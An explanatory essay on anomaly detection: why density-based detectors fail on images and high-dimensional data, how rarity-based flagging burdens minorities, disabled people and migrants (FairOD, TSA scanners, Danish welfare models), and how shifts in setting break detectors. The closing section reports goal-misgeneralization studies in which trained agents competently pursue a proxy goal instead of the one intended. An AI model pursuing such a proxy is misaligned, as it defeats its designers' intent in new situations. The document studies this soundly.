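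Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random foreign case as more deviant than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a score of 0.064 for Glow with CIFAR-10 as the normal class and house numbers as the foreign one. An agent that removed the *most* probable images would have done very well on this test, but it would have failed if house numbers had been the normal class.

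Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the result with an identity from earlier work. For normal images P, foreign images Q and a model M, the average log-density of normal images minus that of foreign ones equals

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model fits a set of images, and the entropy H measures how varied the set is. With a perfect model of P, the second term is zero. The first is positive and favours the correct result, but the difference in entropy can outweigh it if the foreign images are much less varied, as can happen with pictures of house numbers, which are plain compared with pictures of horses and lorries.

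Kim and Yoon repair this by adding noise to each new image before scoring it, with more noise the less the image resembles stored normal ones. A second network, already trained on a large public collection of photographs, measures the resemblance. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of image collections. It worked about as well when the density model received only the noise, without the picture. In that version, all the information about what the picture shows comes from the second network, whose measure of resemblance depends on the photographs somebody chose to train it on.

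Detectors have improved unevenly since 2018. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared thirteen methods on twelve pairs of image collections. The paper's own method uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The method measures how well the model rebuilds a picture and how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the picture. The table gives AUROC for four of the methods, including a plain likelihood score and two strong rivals, DiffPath and EigenScore.

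| Method | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 normal, house numbers foreign | CIFAR-100 normal, faces foreign | House numbers normal, faces foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.636 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.887 | 0.328 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.994 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.996 |

DUO nearly solves the pair of datasets on which Glow failed. But when the normal data is CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects and animals, DUO barely beats guessing at picking out celebrity portraits, which people can do easily. DiffPath does much better on that pair and much worse than guessing on another. DUO's designers also had to choose which internal features to use without seeing any foreign images. They picked the ones that reacted most when they rotated normal pictures or turned them upside down, which is a reasonable guess about what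 sort of difference matters.

The failure is largely confined to images. Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a simple density model on 47 tabular datasets, and it had the highest average score of 14 methods, 0.858. They attribute this to tables having fewer features, under 100 in most cases, and weaker correlations between them. They define failure relative to other methods, so they don't count a dataset called yeast, on which the model did worse than guessing, because most rival methods did too. Even so, this is good evidence that density works much better on tables than on pixels. Part of the reason may be that someone has already chosen which features a table includes.

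### When everyone is unusual in some way

Measuring more features makes the agent flag more ordinary walkers. Suppose it measures d independent features of each walker and flags anyone who falls in the extreme 5% on at least one. The share it flags is 1 − 0.95ᵈ, the calculation behind Boorse's example of 20 blood tests. With 10 features it flags 40% of ordinary walkers, with 50 features 92%, and with 100 features 99%.

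An engineer can bring the total back down to 5% by making each cut-off stricter. With 100 features, a walker would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean on some feature to be flagged, instead of 1.96. But then a walker whose speed is three standard deviations above the mean, who would have been flagged when speed was the only feature, passes as normal because the engineer added 99 others. The cut-offs need less tightening if the features are correlated. If all 100 rose and fell together, the agent would flag 5% with the original cut-off of 1.96.

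Human bodies are a good test because their measurements are correlated. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) used a survey of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. Daniels chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and remarked that cockpit measurements would have served equally well, though later accounts, including *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022), connect the work with cockpits. Daniels counted a man as roughly average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which included somewhat more than a quarter of the men on most measurements.

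Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of these had an average sleeve length. Adding crotch height, torso, hips, neck, waist and thigh in turn reduced the number to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2. Neither of the last two was average on the tenth measurement, crotch length.

Daniels's table also gives the number of men who were average on each measurement separately. If the ten measurements had been independent, only about one man in 350,000 would have been average on all of them. Because the measurements were correlated, 28 men were average on the first five, compared with the 6 expected under independence, but none were average on all ten. Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band and found that 3 of 6,068 people in a US military sample and none of 2,391 civilians were average on every measurement.

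An agent told to restore whatever deviates from average, using Daniels's definition of average, would have judged that all 4,063 men needed correcting. Nobody would use so narrow a band to decide what to remove, but no other width is the natural choice. Daniels wrote that any definition of "approximate average" is "necessarily arbitrary".

A model that estimates all the features jointly avoids part of this trouble, because the engineer sets one cut-off for the whole person. But it gives the highest normality score to a person who is average in every feature, and no such person exists. For d independent features that each follow a bell curve, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all cases lie about √d standard deviations from it, which is ten when d is 100.

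Some statisticians therefore prefer a typicality test, which accepts cases whose log-density is close to the average log-density. If the perfectly average man did turn up, the density rule would rank him as the most normal person on the walkway, while a typicality test based on the same distribution would flag him, given enough features. The typicality test also depends on the scale of measurement. Le Lan and Dinh show that it accepts everyone once the measurements are rescaled to make the density flat.

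Dropping the features that don't matter would help, if one could tell which they are. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using features from four image classifiers and scoring new images by their distance from the training data. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated the foreign images from the normal ones raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign images to find those combinations, and the best ones for one foreign collection made the detector worse at detecting others. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove the difficulty.

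### What normal examples alone can teach

There is also a limit to what anyone can infer from normal examples, however they are recorded. Machine-learning researchers call a case *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could learn to detect such cases without having seen any. They call the task learnable if, as normal examples accumulate, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule available to it, for every combination of normal and foreign distributions under consideration.

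There is a proof that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm trained only on normal data can find the rule with the fewest errors for every possible combination of normal and deviant data. The difficulty is that normal and deviant cases can look alike. Suppose every thief runs past at night, but so does one ordinary walker in a hundred. If there is one thief for every 10,000 ordinary walkers, the rule with the fewest errors lets night runners pass. If half the people on the path are thieves, the rule with the fewest errors flags them. Footage of ordinary walkers is the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on that footage must produce the same rule for both, and the rule will be wrong in one of them.

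Fang and colleagues also found that the task can remain unlearnable without overlap, that is, when thieves never look like ordinary walkers. This happens, for instance, when the available rules are limited in complexity but can accept infinitely many different cases as normal. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, lifted the limit on the rules and let the number of examples needed vary from one distribution to another. They found that the task was still impossible in general, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

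Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many accounts of what is normal. The footage may show people walking at 1.38 and 1.40 metres per second but nobody at exactly 1.39. It is then consistent with a rule that anyone walking at 1.39 is an intruder. Everyone would rightly reject that rule, but only by assuming that similar speeds deserve similar treatment, and that assumption doesn't come from the footage.

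Assumptions like that make the task possible. Garov and Chaudhuri show that an algorithm can learn it if foreign cases always lie at least some fixed distance from normal ones, or if the two never overlap and the density of one changes smoothly. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often have such properties. Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both subject and style. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extend the impossibility results to algorithms that only have to rank cases, and advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

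These results are less discouraging than the impossibility theorems, and they fit the experiments better. But distance and smoothness depend on how the data are represented. Ruff and colleagues show a picture of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a picture of a dog than to pictures of other cats. Someone who wants to separate the cats from the dog has to find features that put the cats on one side and the dog on the other.

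### Everything else

Fang and colleagues put all foreign cases into "one big OOD class". This is enough for their purposes, since the algorithm only has to detect that a case is foreign. But the members of this class may have little else in common. If cats are the normal class, for example, the OOD class includes dogs, lorries and house numbers.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star call such leftovers "residual categories" in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), their study of classification systems such as the International Classification of Diseases. Forms and registers label these categories "other" or "not elsewhere classified", and their members share only their exclusion from the categories that somebody thought worth naming. Who belongs to them therefore depends on the other categories. If the university had recorded on a day when cyclists were present, the cyclists would not have been in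 the residual category, even if they rode in exactly the same way.

An agent with a removal objective responds in the same way to everything in this category, from the lost delivery van to the woman with the placard. When entries build up under "not elsewhere classified", a clerk can read them and propose a new heading, but that isn't possible if an agent removes the entries as they arrive.

### Choosing the features

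Despite this, card fraud systems still catch fraud and factory cameras still catch scratches. Their designers would say that the theorems describe situations that don't arise in practice. Engineers use prior knowledge, rather than picking records at random, to find features on which normal cases lie close together and the cases they care about lie far away.

Kim, Phee and Yoon provide some support for this. They applied their density test to features that other networks had extracted from images and text. The test scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.91 on photographs of manufactured products, but only 0.58 on images of house numbers and 0.50 on film reviews, which is no better than guessing. So a simple density model can be very effective with a good representation, but a representation that is good for one purpose can be useless for another.

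This reply is correct as engineering, but it means that somebody's choice of features defines the target. Whiskers and pupil shape separate cats from dogs, but a shelter looking for sick cats would need other features, and one looking for stolen cats would need information that isn't in the picture. On the walkway, if the features are height and speed, a cyclist can be a deviation and a man in a chicken costume may not be. If the engineer adds colour, the costume becomes a deviation, and so perhaps does a red coat in a town where people wear grey. More footage would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't show which set of features is right.

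Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the choice explicit. One way is to divide each case's density among normal cases by its density under a background distribution, which describes how the designer expects anomalies to be spread. Switching the record from speed to pace rescales both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The plain density rule is the special case where the background is flat, which is how one-class methods assume by default that harmful cases are spread. That default still depends on whether the engineer records speed or pace, because a spread that is even over speeds is uneven over paces.

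To use a better background than the flat one, the university would need to describe, at least roughly, the harm it fears. It might say that thieves linger near the bicycle racks and carry tools. It had hoped to avoid having to describe the harm by learning from normal footage.

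## When the deviation is a person

A woman in a wheelchair crosses the campus walkway to a lecture, heading the same way as everyone else at about the same speed. The agent shuts the gate because the footage rarely shows anyone with her height and outline. Those features may be sensible for spotting delivery vans. She deviates because few people on that walkway use wheelchairs, and a model of what is usual cannot distinguish that reason for deviating from any other.

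### How the size of a group affects its flag rate

The density of a mixed population is the sum of its groups' densities, each weighted by the group's share. So as a group's share shrinks, its typical members look less normal, even if nothing about them changes.

Suppose the agent measures one harmless trait. For 95% of people the trait follows a bell curve centred at 0, and for the other 5% it follows one centred at 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If φ is the standard bell curve, the density for the whole population is

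p(x) = 0.95 φ(x) + 0.05 φ(x − 4).

The engineer sets the threshold at 0.021. The peak value of φ is 0.399, so a perfectly typical member of the majority has a density of 0.95 × 0.399, or 0.379, and passes. A perfectly typical member of the minority, at x = 4, has a density of 0.05 × 0.399 plus a negligible contribution from the majority, or 0.0201. This is below the threshold, so the agent flags this person.

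To find everyone else it flags, set p(x) equal to 0.021. This happens at x = −2.405 and x = 2.575. The density is above the threshold between these points and below it outside them. (To the right of 2.575 it dips to about 0.016 and rises again near 4, but only to 0.0201.)

- In the majority, 0.81% of people lie below −2.405 and 0.50% lie above 2.575, so the agent flags 1.3%.
- In the minority, almost the only way to pass is to lie below 2.575, which is 1.425 standard deviations under the group's own average. About 7.7% do, so the agent flags 92.3%.

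In a town of 10,000, the agent flags about 124 of the 9,500 people in the majority and 461 of the 500 in the minority. The minority makes up 5% of the town but nearly 80% of the people flagged. The few minority members it doesn't flag are those who most resemble the majority.

This calculation does not include harm. If one person in 10,000 is dangerous in each group and the trait is unrelated to being dangerous, the flagged people are as dangerous as everyone else.

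The flag rates change sharply if only the minority's share changes and the two curves and the threshold stay as they were:

| Minority's share of the population | Majority flagged | Minority flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 13% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The 92% figure is so high partly because the threshold lies just above the minority's peak. With a threshold of 0.015, the agent would flag 22.5% of the minority and 0.55% of the majority. The minority's rate would still be about 40 times the majority's.

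A minority's size and how much its members vary both affect how many of them the agent flags. If the minority's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, its peak density would double, and the agent would flag about 25% of its members rather than 92%. A small group can therefore escape notice only if its members are very alike.

Both effects also appear in detectors that never estimate a density for the whole population. In *Fair Outlier Detection*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) examine the local outlier factor, a popular method that compares how crowded a case's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. They imagine a dataset that is 75% male and a distance measure on which people of the same sex tend to be closer together. A man has plenty of other men nearby, but an equally unusual woman's nearest neighbours are further away and many of them are men, so she gets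 a higher score. If the designers instead tuned the measure to mix men and women evenly, without considering smaller gender minorities, those minorities might end up clustered together, and the method would have trouble identifying any of them as outliers.

An agent that removes people can make its own model worse. Suppose the agent in the town of 10,000 excludes everyone it flags and then learns again from those who remain. The minority's share falls from 5% to 0.4%.

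### Asking for equal flag rates

Hiding group membership from the detector seldom works, because other features carry the same information. In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) give the example of a postcode that reveals race, and add that such features give members of a minority more ways to stand out. To show the effect of group size, they simulated two groups with two features, starting with equal numbers and making one group progressively larger. As the gap widened, members of the smaller group received higher anomaly scores and the detector flagged them comparatively more often.

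Shekhar and colleagues set out what a fair detector should do. In the notation used earlier, with H for a harmful case and D for one that the detector flags, the requirements are roughly these:

- *Usefulness*: flagged cases are harmful more often than cases in general, so P(H | D) > P(H).
- *Equal treatment*: once the detector has a person's features, knowing the person's group makes no difference to the decision.
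- *Equal flag rates*: P(D) is the same in every group, which specialists call statistical parity.
- *Equal detection*: a harmful case is as likely to be flagged in one group as in another.
- *Faithful base rates*: within each group, the harmful share of the flagged cases matches the harmful share of the group.

Equal flag rates on their own are easy to achieve and may be worthless. A detector that flagged 5% of people at random would satisfy the requirement. It could also flag real offenders in the majority and random people in the minority, and still pass. Shekhar and colleagues call this "laziness", and equal detection is meant to exclude it. But equal detection requires knowing which cases are harmful, and a detector trained without labels lacks that information.

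They therefore use a substitute. FairOD starts from an ordinary reconstruction model and trains a new one by minimising

α × (rebuilding error) + (1 − α) × (parity penalty) + γ × (ordering penalty).

The parity penalty is the absolute correlation between people's scores and their group. The ordering penalty rises when the new model ranks the members of a group differently from the original model, especially near the top of the list. The settings α and γ control the balance. Training requires knowing each person's group, but the finished detector does not use it. The method assumes that the original model ranked people correctly *within* each group and went wrong only in comparing groups.

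In their most relevant test, Shekhar and colleagues used detectors to look for abusive tweets. A language model had sorted the tweets into African-American and mainstream dialect. The researchers sampled four mainstream tweets for every African-American one, with abusive tweets making up 5% of each group. The ordinary detector flagged 3.7% of the mainstream tweets and 10.2% of the African-American ones, nearly three times the rate, although abuse was equally common in both groups. With FairOD, the rates were 4.9% and 5.3%.

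That is a clear improvement in parity, but neither detector was good at finding abuse. FairOD's AUROC was about 0.57 for both dialects, where guessing gives 0.5. On this dataset, the method mainly divided nearly random flags more evenly between the two groups.

FairOD also did not equalise the flag rates in every dataset. Among credit card customers in Taiwan, the ordinary detector flagged 4.5% of those over 25 and 6.4% of younger customers, while FairOD flagged 4.7% and 6.6%. The parity penalty does not guarantee equal rates, because two groups can have the same average score but different numbers of very high scores.

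Shekhar and colleagues found that FairOD was about as accurate as the ordinary detector, and sometimes more accurate. This is encouraging, but they had made the outliers it was meant to catch equally common in both groups, so equal flag rates were the right answer. Some of the outliers were also harmless, such as the people in a set of census records who earned more than $50,000 a year.

### Why faithful base rates are out of reach

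Shekhar and colleagues also prove that a detector cannot be useful, have equal flag rates and keep base rates faithful, all at once. The proof is short. Let s be a group's share of the population. If the flag rates are equal, s is also the group's share of the flagged cases. The harmful share of the flagged cases and the harmful share of the population are then averages with the same weights:

P(H | D) = Σ s × P(H | D, group), and P(H) = Σ s × P(H | group).

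If the detector is useful, the first sum is larger than the second, so at least one group's term must be larger in the first sum. In that group, harmful cases are more common among flagged people than in the group as a whole.

A useful detector is supposed to collect harmful cases. The danger lies in how people use the flagged cases afterwards. Suppose that 5% of people in both the minority and the majority are harmful, and that the detector flags 5% of each group. Half the people it flags in the minority are harmful, but only 5% of those it flags in the majority are, which is no better than chance. Anyone who treated the flagged cases as a sample of the population would conclude that the minority was ten times as dangerous. Shekhar and colleagues warn of this danger in a loop where flagged cases become training data for the next model.

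### Faces that a network compresses badly

Livanos and Davidson (2024) report in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* that group size explains less in practice than the bell curves suggest. They ran two kinds of detector on about 63,000 photographs of well-known people from the CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild collections. One was a reconstruction model. The other was a one-class network, which learns to map all faces close to a single point and scores a new face by its distance from that point. For each of 111 descriptive tags, such as "Bald", they measured how often people with the tag and people without it were flagged, then divided the higher rate by the lower.

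For more than 70% of the combinations of tag and detector, the ratio was below 1.2, low enough to count as fair in the study. Less than 2% of groups fared badly with both detectors in both collections. These included people tagged "Chubby" or "Double Chin" and people in hats. More often, the result depended on the detector and the collection. In CelebA, the reconstruction model flagged bearded people at more than three times the rate of others, and the one-class network at 1.27 times. In the other collection, neither detector flagged bearded people at a very different rate from others.

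In the CelebA results, rarity alone did not produce a high ratio. People tagged as chubby and people with grey hair each make up 5% or 6% of the collection, but with the reconstruction model the ratio was 2.99 for the chubby group and 1.05 for the grey-haired group. Bald people are rarer, at about 2%, and their ratio was 1.16.

To explain such differences, Livanos and Davidson measured four properties of each group: how badly the network compressed the group's pictures, how much of the error came from the background rather than the face, how unreliable the tag was, and how unequal the group's share was. All four correlated with unfairness, poor compression most strongly and group size least.

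A reconstruction model has room for only a short code, and training rewards it for reducing the total error over all the pictures, so the code keeps details that most faces share. A detail found in one face in twenty gets much less room, unless the network can rebuild it using what it has already learned for other faces. Grey hair is an ordinary hairstyle in another shade, whereas a hat can be almost any shape and colour. As with the bell curves, being small hurts a group when the group is also varied or far from everyone else.

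The ranking of causes needs some caution. A reconstruction model uses the same error to measure poor compression and to choose whom to flag, so poor compression and flagging were bound to be correlated. This is less of a problem for the one-class network, which uses a different score.

The narrower of the two collections, which consists mostly of entertainers, produced more unfairness, with an average ratio of 1.4 against 1.13. The stricter detector, the one-class network with its single centre, was also less fair than the reconstruction model. A campus camera that films one walkway and learns a single, narrow version of normal combines both features that increased unfairness.

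Video detectors built on language models work differently. HyCoVAD, described earlier, judges scenes by written rules, so the number of wheelchair users in the local footage has little direct effect. But one rule requires people to "move in a predictable and safe manner", and the model has to decide whether a man with a severe limp does so. The result could then depend on the share of people like him in the model's original training data, which the university does not control.

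### A mobility scooter on the list

Some datasets that researchers use to compare detectors label disabled people as anomalies. The UCSD clips described earlier, for example, have a "wheelchair" label. A program learns what is normal from the footage, but the dataset's makers specified what counts as a correct detection when they wrote the labels. A program that doesn't flag the wheelchair scores lower.

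The makers of a later dataset explain their reasoning. Mantini, Li and Shah (2020), in *A Day on Campus*, recorded a university walkway for 24 hours with one surveillance camera. They estimated that people walked past 31,675 times, and treated walking as normal. Everything else that involved people or their actions went on a list of 25 types of event, which occurred 721 times in all. The list includes:

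| Event | Times in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Riding a bicycle | 196 |
| Having a conversation | 38 |
| Riding a mobility scooter | 9 |
| Running | 8 |
| Holding a sign | 3 |
| Bag left behind | 2 |
| Person on a knee scooter | 1 |

(A knee scooter supports the leg of someone who has injured a foot or ankle.)

Mantini and colleagues contrast two definitions of an anomaly, one based on criminal or malicious acts and one based on rarity, and choose rarity. They therefore prefer the term "low-frequency events", and they acknowledge that very improbable events are not necessarily more significant for surveillance. The dataset's website, *ADOC*, defines anomalies less carefully, as statistically "rare" events, and gives a person with a mobility scooter as an example.

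Mantini and colleagues designed a scoring method that gives extra weight to improbable events. They argue that it is better for a program to spot a dog walker and miss a few cyclists than the reverse, because dog walkers are rarer. By the same argument, a program should get more credit for catching a kind of event that happened nine times, such as riding a mobility scooter, than for catching one that happened 196 times.

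As far as the paper shows, nothing happened to anyone in the footage. The list is a reasonable test of whether a program can estimate frequencies, and a mobility scooter works as well for that as a golf cart. The trouble would start if the university bought a detector for its high score on such a test and connected it to a gate, because the detector would have earned that score partly by flagging people on mobility scooters.

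### Two buttons at the airport

Airport body scanners show what can happen to people who do not fit a normal that is partly specified in advance rather than learned entirely from data. Until 2023, an officer of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) pressed a button for male or female before a scan, and the software compared the passenger's body with a template for that sex. Someone had decided in advance to use two templates, whatever data the manufacturer used to build them. A mismatch raised an alarm, and an officer then searched the passenger by hand. A transgender woman could set off the alarm whichever button the officer pressed, because her body might differ from both templates.

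GAO's *Aviation Security*, a review by the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the TSA's screening practices could discriminate. TSA officials at all four airports the auditors visited, and all seven outside organisations they interviewed, said that scanners or other practices could lead to more frequent extra screening for some passengers. They named transgender passengers, people with disabilities and people who wear religious headwear. The TSA had not collected the data needed to show how much more frequent it was, and in November 2022 the auditors recommended that it do so.

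By June 2023 the TSA had installed new software on the scanners at about 340 airports. The software removed the need for the buttons and was meant to catch more threats with fewer false alarms. The TSA reported that officers patted down about 27% of passengers who used the updated machines at around 20 selected airports, compared with about 52% in fiscal year 2022.

If the comparison is fair, this is a large improvement for nearly everyone. But the figures cover all passengers together, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between groups narrowed. Removing the two templates also has no obvious benefit for a passenger in a turban or a wheelchair. The TSA introduced a form that records the cause of any extra screening and whether the passenger wore a head covering or used a wheelchair. In October 2023 it was still planning to analyse its data on false alarms and their causes, and the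 auditors' recommendation to check its practices for discrimination remained open.

A passenger who sets off the scanner's alarm loses some time and privacy but usually still catches the flight, because an officer finds nothing wrong. If the scanner's result were final, the same mismatch would keep the passenger off the plane.

### Unusual households in Denmark

Under Danish law, single parents receive extra child allowance and single pensioners receive a supplement. Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most benefits, wants to find people who falsely claim to be single. It uses one of its models, called "Really single", to look for claimants with unusual circumstances.

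Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes the model from partly redacted documents and interviews with officials. The model uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random points and treats a case as an outlier if only a few splits separate it from all the others. This method requires no examples of fraud. The known inputs include income, marital status, partners the person has lived with, how long the person has lived in the area and the country, and the home's size and number of rooms. A second model also works without examples of fraud, grouping similar cases to find unusual patterns of sick leave.

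These two models have a learned normal, but the legal condition that a claimant must be single is specified. The agency uses an unusual household as indirect evidence that a claimant has broken that condition. This evidence is weakest for people whose households are unusual for other reasons. For example, a widow who moved to Denmark five years ago and shares a small flat with her brother's family might look very unusual to the model and still be single.

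Amnesty International found that the law does not clearly define what counts as unusual. It concluded that the models risk singling out migrants, racialised groups, disabled people, older people and people on low incomes, because what counts as typical reflects how the dominant groups in Denmark live. The agency refused requests for the data researchers needed to test the models for bias, so no one outside the agency knows how often the models flag each group.

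The models' output goes onto what the agency calls a "wonder list", and fraud investigators at the agency or in the municipalities look into the people on it. According to Amnesty International, the law does not require the authorities to tell people that an algorithm selected them, which makes the selection hard to challenge. Amnesty also reports that constant surveillance causes benefit recipients serious stress and anxiety, though that surveillance includes tip-offs from neighbours and repeated checks as well as algorithms.

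The agency replied that it makes no automated decisions to anyone's detriment, which would be illegal, and that a caseworker reviews every case before anything happens. It said its controls have a clear purpose, are proportionate and aim to ensure correct payments. It also rejected Amnesty International's argument that the models amount to social scoring, which the European Union's AI Act bans.

The caseworkers matter because the Danish models select people for investigation, and the single widow keeps her allowance if the investigator does the job properly. But she and other people with unusual households still have to go through an investigation, while a fraudster with an ordinary household is less likely to face one. A system with a removal objective would stop her allowance before anyone investigated.

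### Three remedies and their gaps

More footage of the same walkway would not lower the flag rate for wheelchair users. In the bell-curve example, that rate depends on the minority's share of the training data, which stays at 5% whether the university records for ten weeks or ten years. The university would instead have to film wheelchair users out of proportion to their numbers or give them extra weight in training. In the example, raising the minority's share from 5% to 10% lowers its flag rate from 92% to 13%.

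In Shekhar and colleagues' comparison, a reweighting method of this kind brought the flag rates for the two dialects to 4.8% and 5.7%, but on one of their artificial datasets it widened the gap, from 3.6% and 8.1% to 2.1% and 19.8%. (The table gives the same flag rates for another method on both datasets, so one set of figures may be a copying error.) Livanos and Davidson's findings also suggest that extra pictures would help less for a group whose members vary a lot.

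Even when reweighting works, the learned normal now describes the mixture of people the university has decided the agent should expect, rather than what is usual on the walkway. That is a good decision, but it did not come from the footage. The university also has to think of each group beforehand. It might remember wheelchair users and forget the student on a knee scooter, who passed the camera once in 24 hours.

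Equal flag rates avoid some of these difficulties because they set the result directly. In the town of 10,000, the agent flagged about 585 people, 124 from the majority and 461 from the minority. If it flagged the same number at equal rates, about 556 would come from the majority and 29 from the minority. This would help the minority a great deal, but the agent would still flag 585 people for a trait that has nothing to do with harm.

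Deepak P and Abraham defend sharing the burden in proportion to group size by appealing to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, such as their ethnicity. An opponent could reply that some groups may really commit more of a given offence. Deepak P and Abraham deliberately disregard such differences, partly so that detectors do not reinforce stereotypes. Their approach seems fair when the burden is a short conversation with a guard. It is a much weaker defence of removal, because innocent people would still be excluded, even if in proportion to group size.

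These methods also have practical gaps. Deepak P and Abraham's method adjusts the distances between people according to their group, so it requires each person's group when making a decision. Shekhar and colleagues object that this is unlawful in some fields, so they use group membership only in training. Someone also has to choose which groups to equalise, and an equal rate for wheelchair users as a whole can hide a much higher rate for those in large powered chairs. Shekhar and colleagues can account for several characteristics, such as race and sex, but they treat each one separately because combining them produces groups too small to learn from reliably. The smallest groups, which the mechanism harms most, are therefore the hardest to protect.

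The remaining option is for the agent to stop treating rarity as evidence and instead compare how often a trait occurs among harmful people and among harmless ones. In the bell-curve example, the trait is equally common in both, so the ratio is 1 for every value of x and the agent has no reason to flag anyone for it, whatever the minority's size. Doubling the minority's share of the training data also reduces the number of people flagged in the town of 10,000, from about 585 to about 150 at the same threshold, but the agent still flags those 150 for a harmless trait.

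If the agent ignores rarity, the university loses the main attraction of a learned normal, which was that nobody had to say what harm looks like or supply examples of it. The agent may also miss a kind of harm that nobody has foreseen. The university could still have someone look at rare cases, as long as rarity was never a reason for removal.

Evidence of harm does not guarantee fairness either. Two of the four Danish models that Amnesty International examined learn from labelled examples instead of looking for outliers. One predicts fraudulent maternity benefit claims from roughly 30 known cases. That very small sample can include only fraud that somebody detected, so it would over-represent any group that investigators used to check more closely. The other, "Model abroad", estimates how strong a claimant's ties to other countries are, and citizenship is one of its inputs. The agency uses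 it to prioritize investigating people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. A Turkish citizen could therefore move up the list even if their household is ordinary.

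## New places and changing times

Suppose a hospital across the road borrows the university's agent and connects it to a camera on the path to its entrance. People there walk at 1.0 metres per second on average, compared with 1.4 on the campus, with the same standard deviation of 0.25. The agent still treats speeds between 0.91 and 1.89 as normal, because that range held 95% of walkers on the campus. About 36% of people at the hospital walk more slowly than 0.91, so the agent flags about 36% of passers-by there, compared with 5% on the campus.

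People at the hospital are no more dangerous than people on the campus, so nearly all the extra flags there are mistakes. If the base rate is still one in 10,000 and the agent again catches 99% of harmful cases, about one removal in 500 would be justified on the campus, compared with about one in 3,600 at the hospital.

Designers make the normal region as small as they can, so most moves to a new place put cases outside it. A move can also shrink the set of targets, if people in the new place vary less and stay inside the old region. Resetting the threshold so that the agent again flags 5% of people doesn't help much. With the campus model, the agent would then flag everyone slower than 0.59 metres per second, who are the patients with the most trouble walking.

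A camera that stays in one place can also mistake normal things for deviations when conditions around it change. *Renormaly* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, describes how changes in lighting, background or viewpoint make normal products look defective. The detector compares each picture with statistics from the original set-up, so it treats the change of set-up as a deviation. The paper proposes giving the detector a few pictures of normal products under the new conditions, without modifying the detector itself. *CANDI* (2026) reports excessive false alarms in detectors that monitor streams of measurements. It uses some of those false alarms to update the detector, since they show which normal patterns it had learned too little about. An agent that removed everything it flagged would lose this information.

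If a third of the people on a path look like intruders, the agent is most likely wrong about the path. A sensible agent might notice this, but a model that only scores individual cases can't, so a designer has to add a separate check. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends monitoring the data for a change in the underlying process. When the monitor detects a change, the system suspends its decisions and retrains on data from the new conditions before it resumes.

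It is sensible to suspend a removal agent when conditions change and retrain it on new data, but the agent stops nobody while it is suspended, and a large attack can also look like a change in conditions. Somebody also has to confirm that the new data are normal, or the agent may learn to treat an attack as normal.

### Two goals that training cannot tell apart

At the hospital, the agent is wrong about what is usual. An agent can also learn the wrong goal even if it is right about what is usual.

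*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that receive correct feedback throughout training but still end up pursuing something their designers did not intend. In a new situation, such a system can still do what the designers wanted, but it competently does something else that happened to earn the same reward in training. This differs from *goal misspecification*, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people want (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

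The standard example comes from a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a level full of obstacles and reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

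Shah and colleagues built a game that is closer to a removal objective. An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. They trained the agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, the agent had often destroyed every monster, so shields were useless, but it kept collecting them and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

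The agent in this game brought about the unfamiliar situation by succeeding. Similarly, if a walkway agent removed every real hazard, everything unusual that remained would be harmless.

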